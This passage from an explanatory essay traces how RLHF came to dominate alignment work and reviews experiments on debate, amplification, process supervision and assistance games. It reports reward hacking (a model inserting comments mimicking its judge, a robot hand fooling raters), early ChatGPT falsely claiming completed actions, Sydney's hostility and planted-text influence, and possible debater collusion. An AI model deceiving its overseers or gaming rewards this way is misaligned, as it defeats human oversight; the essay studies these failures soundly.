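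ChatGPT followed in November 2022. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), the OpenAI researcher Liam Fedus says the team started from the same language model as InstructGPT and trained it in a similar way. They added conversational data, which helped a great deal. They had not wanted to oversell ChatGPT as a fundamental advance, but analysts at the bank UBS estimated it had 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

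### How much the lead depended on circumstances

The idea of RLHF did not depend on OpenAI. Ziegler and colleagues mention that Böhm and colleagues were also training a reward model on human ratings of summaries in 2019 and using it for reinforcement learning. Others had used human ratings as a reward in translation and dialogue. Without OpenAI, somebody else would probably have tried RLHF on a large language model within a few years.

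The timing depended more on circumstances. Christiano had considered using simulated feedback in the 2017 experiments, until his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. Irving was more convinced than Christiano that the work should continue with language models. OpenAI also happened to employ both a team interested in alignment and the people building some of the largest language models.

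A delay to RLHF seems less likely to have put debate or amplification ahead, because weak language models held them back as well. Christiano had expected both to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He later judged that they needed models about a hundred times larger. If RLHF had arrived in 2022 instead of 2019, both methods would still have lacked large enough models.

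RLHF's nearest rival was ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tests a refined version of this. People write comments on a model's summaries, a model revises the summaries to take account of the comments, and training then teaches it to imitate the best revisions. Three comparisons of supervised training with RLHF give different answers about which works better:

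| Study | What the percentages count | Supervised training | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Wins over human-written summaries | 43% | 61% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wins over the other model on customers' requests | 27% | 73% |
| *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* | Wins over human-written summaries | 51% | 35% |

The 2020 result is impressive because the RLHF model beat a supervised model ten times its size. Some of RLHF's advantage came from its longer summaries, which raters tended to prefer. In a comparison of two models of equal size, length explained about a third of the gap.

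The last comparison is less fair to RLHF because it compares InstructGPT, a general assistant, with a model trained to write summaries. Still, the supervised method needed only 100 samples of human feedback. Casper and colleagues also cite several other supervised methods with results competitive with RLHF.

The InstructGPT experiment is closest to the commercial question. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, and to the supervised model 73 per cent of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these figures correspond to score gaps of ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7, and ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. RLHF would account for a little under 60 per cent of the total improvement, and supervised training for the rest. This is only a rough estimate, because by the same formula GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt would score about as well as the supervised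 model, but it did worse in direct tests.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

In early 2023 Christiano argued about RLHF's commercial importance with Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports work on risks from AI. Christiano held that RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' income, because he thought imitation worked nearly as well and developers had other ways to deal with obvious faults. The more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it.

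According to Christiano, ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant, anyone could easily try it, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. His evidence on RLHF was a comparison of two OpenAI models, one trained to imitate outputs that people rated highly and the other trained with RLHF. In head-to-head tests he had seen, RLHF brought a real but modest improvement. The comparison is suggestive at best, because OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data.

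Habryka answered that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He added that no other company except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, had set up its own RLHF system in the meantime. He also thought RLHF gives developers finer control. In his view, it would be much harder to write enough good dialogues to teach a chatbot everything it should avoid, and offensive remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

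Fedus's account contradicts the first of these claims. ChatGPT's underlying model was an improved version of GPT-3, and the conversational data mattered a lot. But Fedus compares ChatGPT with InstructGPT, which was already trained with RLHF, so his account doesn't show whether OpenAI could have built a successful product without RLHF.

Ouyang and colleagues' results on toxic text are some evidence against Habryka's view. Their supervised model produced the least toxic text of all their models, though raters liked its text least, perhaps because its replies were very short or broken. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful language. However, these tests used standard prompts, and members of the public try much harder to make a chatbot misbehave.

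Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot (Sydney), which became hostile towards users in February 2023. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If the guess was right, the next best method after RLHF had failed badly in public. Others replied that Microsoft had probably trained it poorly even for supervised learning, since it repeated itself more than older supervised models did. Sydney could also search the web, so users could try to influence it by planting text for it to find.

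They also disagreed about whether someone else would have done the work. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held back if someone had argued that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. As evidence, he wanted examples of RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano's group. In September 2022, DeepMind published a dialogue system trained on human judgements, but Irving was one of its developers. The work by Böhm and colleagues is better evidence that others would have had the idea, though it does not show that a company would have turned it into a product.

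Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano eventually guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. If Habryka is closer, it is harder to say how other approaches would have fared without RLHF, because they may also have received some of the extra attention and money.

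Both considered imitation the next best choice after RLHF, and neither suggested that a company without RLHF would have turned to debate or assistance games. So RLHF probably did not keep debate or assistance games out of commercial products in 2022. If it held them back, it must have been by changing what researchers worked on and which problems seemed urgent.

### The argument that RLHF helped

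Christiano believes that RLHF helped the more advanced methods. Casper and colleagues quote his description of it as a "basic solution" that makes it easier to work on harder alignment problems. One of his reasons is that a researcher who warns that RLHF will fail in some unusual way persuades few people before anyone has built a working version or seen the failure. Another is that turning a theory into a system teaches researchers skills they will need for later methods, including ones quite different from RLHF.

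The early papers fit this account. Ziegler and colleagues ended their paper by explaining that amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all need people and AI to communicate in language, and called their own work a step in that direction. Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as a building block for the same three methods. They mentioned a 2021 project that used RLHF to summarise whole books, a task that people find hard to judge directly. The researchers split each book into passages short enough for people to evaluate, much as amplification splits up a hard question.

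RLHF also gave researchers real failures to study. Besides the model that copied sentences, Ziegler and colleagues describe a training run in which a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The error also reversed the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the text stayed fluent. They had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished. Before RLHF, people who worried that an AI system might competently pursue the wrong goal had fewer examples of this kind.

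Some alignment researchers objected that AI companies would have developed RLHF anyway because they needed it for their products, so safety researchers could have spent those years on the problems that RLHF leaves unsolved. The more certain it was that others would develop RLHF, the less Christiano gained by doing it himself. He replied that starting on RLHF earlier also lets researchers start earlier on whatever comes next.

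Christiano himself gave a better argument against the value of his work. Most methods that build on RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and seem to have started working only with later models, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied approaches that suit smaller models. Some work on debate did not need RLHF. In 2019, Perez and colleagues ran debate experiments in which the debaters only quoted sentences from a text. Before 2022, RLHF therefore probably helped the alternatives mainly by training people and increasing interest, and led to few experimental results.

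### The argument that RLHF hides problems

RLHF teaches models to avoid behaviour that looks bad to raters. Critics worry that this hides the signs of a problem without fixing its cause, and that companies then see less need for a deeper solution. This would reduce demand for interpretability, debate and other methods that could detect or correct what raters miss.

Researchers have seen models learn to appear successful without doing the task. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The raters saw only a flat image, and the hand learned to move between them and the object instead of reaching for it. Casper and colleagues warn that people will struggle to notice many of RLHF's failures, because the method optimises for human approval.

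In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, the author asked ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. Both named her Mei and described her as shy, studious and diligent, with parents who expected too much of her. The essay argues that training had taught the models to avoid slurs but had not removed the stereotypes behind them. Two answers are weak evidence, but they illustrate how a model can pass an obvious test and still have the underlying fault.

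RLHF also seems to reassure its developers. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel about plans for more capable systems, Schulman says that training with RLHF feels very safe because the model's only goal is to produce text that a person will approve of. He adds that a model carrying out long tasks with tools might have reasons to do strange things along the way. His confidence was limited to a particular use of RLHF, and one interview cannot establish that this confidence reduced anyone's interest in other methods.

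Christiano accepts that RLHF can hide symptoms but doubts that this prevents research, because researchers can still train models without it. They can also use deliberately weak judges and have better judges check the results, which lets them study how a model misleads its overseer. In his view, RLHF makes realistic failures of this kind easier to produce. He also thinks it is too optimistic to expect visible faults to force companies to look for deep solutions, since they would first try many other superficial ones.

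Habryka's comments on Sydney support Christiano here. Sydney's faults were about as visible as a chatbot's can be, and Habryka expected Microsoft to fix them with RLHF. Schulman describes an even simpler fix. Early versions of ChatGPT claimed to have sent emails or called a taxi, and OpenAI mostly fixed this with about 30 training examples. When companies can fix a fault this easily, they have little reason to adopt debate, whether or not RLHF is available. The argument from hidden symptoms is more convincing for faults that no easy method removes, such as errors in work that raters cannot check.

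### The argument that RLHF weakened a consensus

Some critics think that any method based on human evaluations will fail with very capable AI, and that alignment researchers should have agreed on this and told everyone else. In their view, RLHF made agreement harder to reach by creating an appearance of progress. People who might have looked for a completely different approach, such as agent foundations, could instead believe that gradual improvements would be enough.

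Christiano concedes that this objection would be powerful if the approach really were hopeless, because most of the benefits he claims for RLHF would then be illusory. But he thinks the arguments that it is hopeless have gaps. Almost all of them apply to systems beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond. It is also unclear whether a model would learn to deceive its trainers despite simple precautions. He says the existing arguments make this plausible but don't justify being 90 per cent sure of it instead of 50. Researchers might also fundamentally improve RLHF, for example by giving human judges help from AI.

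It is doubtful that there was a consensus to weaken. Soares and Fallenstein argued for basic theory in 2014, while Christiano has held since 2015 that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment involve people evaluating what an AI system does. These were already two different programmes before RLHF's first big success. That success may have drawn newcomers towards one of them, but nobody in the exchange offered figures on how many people changed their minds.

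Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that improving current systems did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman ones, but it let them see quickly what worked and what did not. This quick feedback is probably a large part of RLHF's appeal to researchers. Theoretical work on agent foundations cannot provide it, so newcomers might have preferred practical work even if everyone had agreed that RLHF would eventually fail.

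### Commercial usefulness

Other critics think that RLHF took the lead because it makes better products. *The Artificiality of Alignment* calls much of alignment work "product development in disguise" and compares RLHF to the focus groups that companies have long used in marketing. The essay argues that it is easier to choose values that make a chatbot generally useful than values that would prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic need to sell their models, so they favour research that helps make chatbots useful.

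OpenAI's researchers were considering commercial use by 2022. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that spending more on aligning existing models was, at the time, more cost-effective for their customers than training larger ones. They also tried to prevent RLHF from making the model worse at other tasks, reasoning that if alignment did this, people would have an incentive to use more capable, unaligned models.

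The history only partly fits the critics' account. Christiano and Irving started work on RLHF with debate and amplification in mind, years before there was a product. Commercial use better explains why RLHF kept growing after 2020 than why it started. This explanation also suggests the outcome depended less on chance. If companies were always going to choose the method that improved their products most cheaply, RLHF or something like it would have won from many different starting points.

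Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, goes further by arguing that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. A similar argument is that alignment resembles the mechanisms that stop nuclear bombs from exploding at random, because nobody would build bombs without those mechanisms, and fewer people would want to use or invest in AI without methods like RLHF. These are reasons to think that RLHF's success was harmful, but they do not imply that it reduced support for other approaches. The same reasons would apply to another approach, such as debate, if it made commercial AI more reliable.

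### The 2023 survey of RLHF's limits

Researchers had published accounts of individual faults in RLHF before it reached the public, including the Atari agent whose real score collapsed and the summariser that copied. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, a survey by Casper and 31 colleagues gathered many more. They noted that research and product teams already knew about many of these faults, but that little public work had set them out systematically. Outsiders therefore got a full account only after RLHF had succeeded, though developers had adopted it knowing some of its weaknesses.

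The survey groups the problems by stage: collecting human feedback, training the reward model, and training the final model against it. It counts the robot hand among the problems that better RLHF could solve, since the raters would have done better with a fuller view. One of the limits it calls fundamental is that people can easily be misled, so a confident wrong answer earns a high reward whenever raters believe it.

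AI assistance does not completely solve this problem, because someone must first make sure the assisting AI is aligned. In three experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, people disagreed with an AI system's feedback in up to 10, 22 and 46 per cent of cases.

Casper and colleagues expected RLHF to remain important and advised developers to combine it with other safeguards, including interpretability and outside audits. They warned that relying on RLHF alone risks "doubling-down on flawed approaches". Developers could therefore keep using it after 2023 without ignoring the survey's advice, provided they added other protections.

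The survey lists debate, recursive reward modelling and process supervision among the ways to improve the feedback used in RLHF. It presents assistance games, RLHF's clearest rival, mainly as a framework for analysing RLHF, for instance to decide when a system should ask a person for feedback.

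## Experiments on the alternatives and when they began to work

Christiano remarked that most of the methods that build on RLHF had to wait for models better than GPT-3. If he was right, experiments in which people play the part of the AI should have succeeded early, because people could already argue well in 2018. Experiments with language models should have begun to succeed around 2023, and methods that need no language model should not have had to wait for one. Debates between language models fit these predictions fairly well, but assistance games and debates between people do not.

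### Debates between people

Irving and colleagues tested their 2018 proposal for debate with one small experiment. Two programs could see a whole image of a handwritten digit and disagreed about which digit it was. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the judge was 88.9 per cent accurate when the programs debated and 59.4 per cent accurate when the pixels were random. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2 and 48.2 per cent. This was an easier test than a debate in words, because a program could choose misleading pixels but not invent them.

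The first serious tests in ordinary language came four years later. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read science-fiction stories and argue for either the right or the wrong answer to questions about them. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection that many later debate experiments also use. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with each story to choose between two answers. They did best when they also saw extracts the writers had picked, and adding the writers' arguments did not improve their results further.

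The same researchers suspected that judges needed to see each side answer the other, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) they added counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes. Under the simpler of two scoring rules, judges who saw only the story and extracts were right 74.8 per cent of the time, and those who also saw both rounds of argument were right 72.2 per cent. The difference could easily be due to chance. People wrote all the arguments in both studies, so weak language models cannot explain the failures.

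Debate first helped human judges in 2023, again with human debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and short verified quotations from the story, but could question both sides and decide when to stop. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time with debate and 74 per cent with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer that is wrong in half of the cases. Consultancy imitates the worst case of RLHF, where people cannot tell a true output from one that only sounds true.

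Someone could have run this experiment in 2018, since it needed no language model. The design changed between 2022 and 2023, with practised debaters, more rounds and a judge who could steer the discussion. The comparison also became easier for debate. In 2022 the judges could skim the story for themselves, while in 2023 they started close to 50-50 and had no other source of evidence. Even so, debate's first success with people seems to have depended on somebody working on the method.

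### Debates between language models

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggested that GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive as well as people do, or that they might not have worked hard enough on its instructions.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* gave more direct evidence that the models were too weak. It reported that models in Anthropic's earlier attempts failed to engage with their opponents and were not coherent enough for several rounds of argument. The new experiment avoided this problem by having each debater write a single opening statement without seeing the other's. Anthropic trained a debater based on its model Claude 2 to win, and trained a judge alongside it to pick the right answer. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent. A judge that saw no arguments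 stayed at about 67 per cent.

A clearer success followed in early 2024. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) again used the QuALITY stories, with judges who had no access to the text. For the strongest debaters, the researchers generated 16 versions of each argument with GPT-4-Turbo and kept the most persuasive one.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
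|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

They then compared 20 debaters built from four language models. The judge found the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped them more when they argued for the truth. More persuasive consultants led the judge to the right answer less often. Persuasiveness depended more on the underlying model than on the methods used to improve its arguments. This comparison is some of the best evidence for Christiano's explanation, because the rules stayed the same while the models changed.

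Consultancy is a weak baseline, however. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, notes that the AI judge in one earlier study believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. If the consultant is wrong in half of the cases, such a judge will be right only about half of the time.

Hiding the text from the judge also makes debate look better, because the debaters' quotations give the judge facts it could not otherwise learn. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, and in most of them gave the judge the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, but on the other tasks it brought little or no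 advantage. This matters for oversight because an expert AI system may reason better than its overseer without having more information.

Later experiments without hidden text suggest that the outcome depends on who judges and how capable the models are. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles. One copy of the debater proposed an answer and another criticised it. The judge's score was the average of its performance on right and wrong answers. In the three pairs with the most capable models, this score was 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy. In the other two, debate made no difference. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead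 of just summarising them.

Debate has also helped human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate, and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after a consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific topics across five experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy did not help. The starting figure is low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken view of the topic. The final figure is still not far above guessing.

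AI judges in the same study gave mixed results. With no mistaken beliefs planted beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to 78.9, though that drop could be due to chance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges. It gave 369 people debates about detective stories, with one side's speeches rewritten to add length, jargon, fallacies or a misleading emphasis on early information. The rewrites moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. Better models will not necessarily solve this problem, since they may also be better at exploiting judges' weaknesses.

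### Training models with debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most experiments have only asked existing models to argue. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), one of the early exceptions, reports that training a model to win debates against itself raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on questions about text the judge could not see.

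Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test two years later. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model judged the solutions, and its verdicts served as the reward. In the ordinary version, the model being trained soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. It inserted comments that imitated the judge's voice, and by 60 per cent of the way through training nearly all its solutions contained them.

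In the debate version, the model also learned to write critiques. If the judge gave a solution a reward of r, the critique of that solution earned 1 - r. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak instead of collapsing. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without debate and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those two. The steadier accuracy is more useful than the higher peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

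Success depended on details that researchers had to find by experiment. When critiques had no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they think models trained by debate will usually learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose even as the critic learned to win with false objections.

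It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the contest between two trained debaters. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by generating up to 50 solutions to a problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, then favouring those the judge liked best. On programming problems, favouring the judge's preferred solutions lowered accuracy, and adding a critic largely reversed the loss. But selecting the most effective critiques was not measurably better than using a critic that simply followed instructions. The experiment covered only 28 questions, and full training might produce tricks that selection does not.

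Early success also does not guarantee that debate will work for much stronger systems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the gap widened. The study also assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

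### Theory without models

Theorists do not need a language model to study debate, so their progress is another way to check Christiano's explanation. The 2018 theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with exponentially more. In 2025 they proposed a solution to the problem of long, tangled arguments that Barnes and Christiano had described in 2020. In their proposal, one system breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so an honest system does not always have to find the exact flaw.

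*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem efficient debate can decide, the judge has to read only on the order of log n bits of the transcript, where n is the size of the problem. For a problem with a million bits of input, log n is about 20, so the judge could read far less than the problem's full input. The theorem assumes ideal debaters, but it suggests that human time need not be the main obstacle.

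Researchers proposed a solution to the problem of tangled arguments five years after identifying it. Weak models cannot have caused this delay. The mathematics may simply have been hard, but few people were working on it, and more theorists might have found a solution sooner.

### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

The first amplification experiments were even simpler than those on debate. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues trained a small network on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding shortest paths in a graph. OpenAI's 2021 project on summarising books, which combined amplification with RLHF, was a much more realistic test. GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had a summary of the whole book.

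The results were promising but unreliable. Readers who knew the books rated about 5 per cent of the model's summaries as highly as an average human-written one. The project is a partial exception to Christiano's remark because the method did something useful with GPT-3 itself.

In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people judge a model's output, and the simplest way they can do this is by writing critiques. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the models sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. This supports Christiano's view that the method needed stronger models, though the 2022 result suggests that it could work before GPT-4.

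In some of the newest debate experiments, Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit of a full debate, and that later replies made no measurable difference. A judge who reads one critique is close to the assisted judge that Leike and colleagues had in mind for recursive reward modelling. Replies do help in some settings, such as when Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened their judge in 2026. Where replies add nothing, a successful debate experiment also supports recursive reward modelling.

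### Process supervision

The two main early studies of process supervision seem to disagree. In 2022 a DeepMind team compared rewarding correct steps with rewarding correct answers on primary-school maths word problems. Both methods produced similar rates of wrong final answers, and rewarding answers required less labelling. But the methods differed in how often correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. With feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated it, that share fell to 3.4 per cent, from 14.0 per cent for the best earlier system.

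A year later Lightman and colleagues found that training a reward model on steps clearly improved final answers too. They used harder competition problems, had a model based on GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each one, and used a reward model to choose among them. The reward model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for one trained on final answers and 69.6 per cent for taking the most common answer.

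These results are compatible. On easy problems, a correct answer usually means the steps were correct, so labels for each step add little information about the answer. On harder problems, a solution can go wrong in many places, and knowing where helps. Lightman and colleagues also had far more step labels. Neither study shows how process supervision would have performed with GPT-3, but the 2022 team had improved reasoning before GPT-4's release.

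A related result from 2026 is less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues told their model to write its solutions in short numbered steps, hoping to make the judge harder to fool. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then dropped quickly. The judge still rewarded the final answer rather than the individual steps, so the experiment tested the format and not process supervision itself.

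### Assistance games

Of the alternatives, assistance games took the longest to work at scale. The 2016 paper that defined them proved some general results and tested the idea on a small navigation task. Laidlaw and colleagues published the first large-scale solution in 2025, using a Minecraft task with more than 10^400 possible goals, too many to consider one by one.

Laidlaw and colleagues started from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They added predictions of what the person would do next and which actions would earn a reward, so the assistant could plan without listing every goal. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning without planning, and human players needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings with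 its help.

Weak language models cannot explain this delay, because the assistant did not use a language model. DeepMind had published AlphaZero in 2017, so the missing part was a way to adapt the search to an unknown goal. Finding it may have taken eight years because it was difficult, or because few researchers were looking for it. The July 2026 papers are again theoretical, so they do not show whether the method would work for a language assistant.

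### How well the dates fit Christiano's remark

| Approach | Proposed | First serious test | First clear success | Language model in that success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 | None |
| Debate between models | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Amplification | 2018 | 2021 | 2021, partial | GPT-3 |
| Model-written critiques | 2018 | 2022 | 2022 | OpenAI models of the GPT-3 era |
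| Process supervision | By 2022 | 2022 | 2022 for reasoning, 2023 for answers | A DeepMind model, then GPT-4 |
| Assistance games | 2016 | 2025 | 2025 | None |

Christiano's remark is most accurate for debate between models. He later estimated that debate needed models about a hundred times larger than Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model that OpenAI listed at 6.7 billion parameters. That would be about 670 billion parameters, nearly four times the size of the full GPT-3. Size turned out to be only a rough guide to ability. The debater in Wells and colleagues' 2026 experiment had about 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the full GPT-3, but it had already almost mastered the mathematics problems they used.

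The remark is less accurate for book summaries and critiques, which were partly working by 2022, and it does not apply to assistance games. RLHF's commercial success also cannot explain the earliest delays, because no one seriously tested debate in language between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. RLHF may still have slowed work on debate in those years by taking up much of Irving's and Christiano's time.

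### Weak models or too little work

A method can look immature because few people have worked on it or because it needs better models. In both cases, early experiments fail and later ones succeed. Models improved over the same years in which researchers learned how to set up a debate, so we cannot tell from the dates alone which change mattered more.

Researchers could test whether better models or better methods made the alternatives work by changing each separately. Suppose an early form of debate gives a judge no help with a model like GPT-3, while a 2026 form with a 2026 model raises the judge's accuracy by ten points. Researchers could run the early form on the new model with little extra development, and the new form on the old model.

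| Early debate on the new model | New debate on the old model | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| +9 points | +1 point | Weak models |
| +1 point | +9 points | Too little development |
| +1 point | +1 point | Both |

If debate was held back by both too little research and a lack of capable models, more research before 2022 would have produced few results at the time, but debate would have been ready when capable models arrived.

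Existing experiments cover parts of this table. Khan and colleagues kept the rules fixed and found that better models made debate more useful. Kenton and colleagues reported in 2024 that changing the number of rounds or giving the judge worked examples had little effect, while stronger debaters led to somewhat more accurate judgments. These results suggest that weak models had held debate back. Debates between people come closest to holding ability constant, and there the redesign between 2022 and 2023 seems to explain the improvement. The rules also seem to matter when the model is capable, because without DeepMind's word limit the same model learned to win by writing too much.

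A simpler check for assistance games would be to run the 2025 solution, which builds on a method from 2017, on 2018 hardware or with equivalent computing power, and see how large a game it solves. A good result would show that better ideas could have produced a working assistant years earlier, but not that RLHF was to blame for the lack of ideas.

Developers have trained new models to be chatbots, which complicates rerunning old forms of debate on them. Kenton and colleagues suspected in 2024 that this training favours answering questions directly over judging debates, since users ask direct questions and most benchmarks contain them. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to keep to a consistent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. If RLHF has made models worse at debating or judging, a rerun would underestimate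 what debate could do with models trained for it. But RLHF also helped teach models to follow instructions, which they must be able to do to debate without special training. A fairer test would include models trained as much for debate as for chat.

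## What conference papers show about the share of each approach

If RLHF's success drew researchers away from other approaches, their publications should show some sign of it. The most detailed count is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, November 2026), written with Serena Oduro. Silva sorted 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing and three cover AI ethics. Silva was studying whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, not comparing RLHF with its rivals, but the categories do separate several of the approaches.

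### How Silva sorted the papers

A language model used titles and abstracts to sort the papers into AI safety, AI ethics, the reliability of narrower systems, and everything else. Safety meant work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. The model classified borderline papers as safety or ethics, because the second stage could remove papers but not recover excluded ones. This gave 3,172 possible safety papers.

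In the second stage, another version of the model, with a longer prompt, classified each paper by whether safety was a main aim or only a side note. It removed the papers where safety was a side note and assigned each of the rest one main topic from a list of 19. That left 2,182 safety papers, about 3 per cent of all the papers.

| Main topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
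| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| The other 14 topics | 451 | 20.7% |

To check for errors, Silva had a second language model from a different family repeat both stages on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether to keep a paper after the first stage. They agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether the paper's concern was a main aim, which is less impressive than it sounds. Most papers pass this test, so two models answering at random in the same proportions would already agree about 72 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the models close:

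(0.85 - 0.72)/(1 - 0.72) = 0.46.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. When the models sorted papers into broad topic groups, they again agreed 85 per cent of the time, but the kappa was 0.83 because chance agreement is much rarer with many groups.

One author then settled 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the original label in 96 of them. In 18 of the 30 disagreements about the first stage, the author thought the original model had kept a paper it should have dropped. Nobody checked the topics by hand, and the checks could not catch mistakes that both models made. The totals for large topics are therefore fairly reliable, but a few errors could noticeably change the count for a topic with 37 papers.

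### Which approaches the categories cover

Alignment training is the closest category to preference-based training, but the two differ. Silva places alignment training in a group called "Capability Control & Unlearning", so it may include papers on making a model forget dangerous knowledge. It probably also leaves out many RLHF papers, because a paper belongs under general machine learning if its abstract presents a new way of learning from preferences only as a way to improve performance.

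The conferences' own subject areas have the same problem. A list of papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes one about training models on conflicting preferences. The paper's keywords include "AI Safety", but its subject area is large language models. The count of 398 papers on alignment training therefore probably misses some research on preference-based training.

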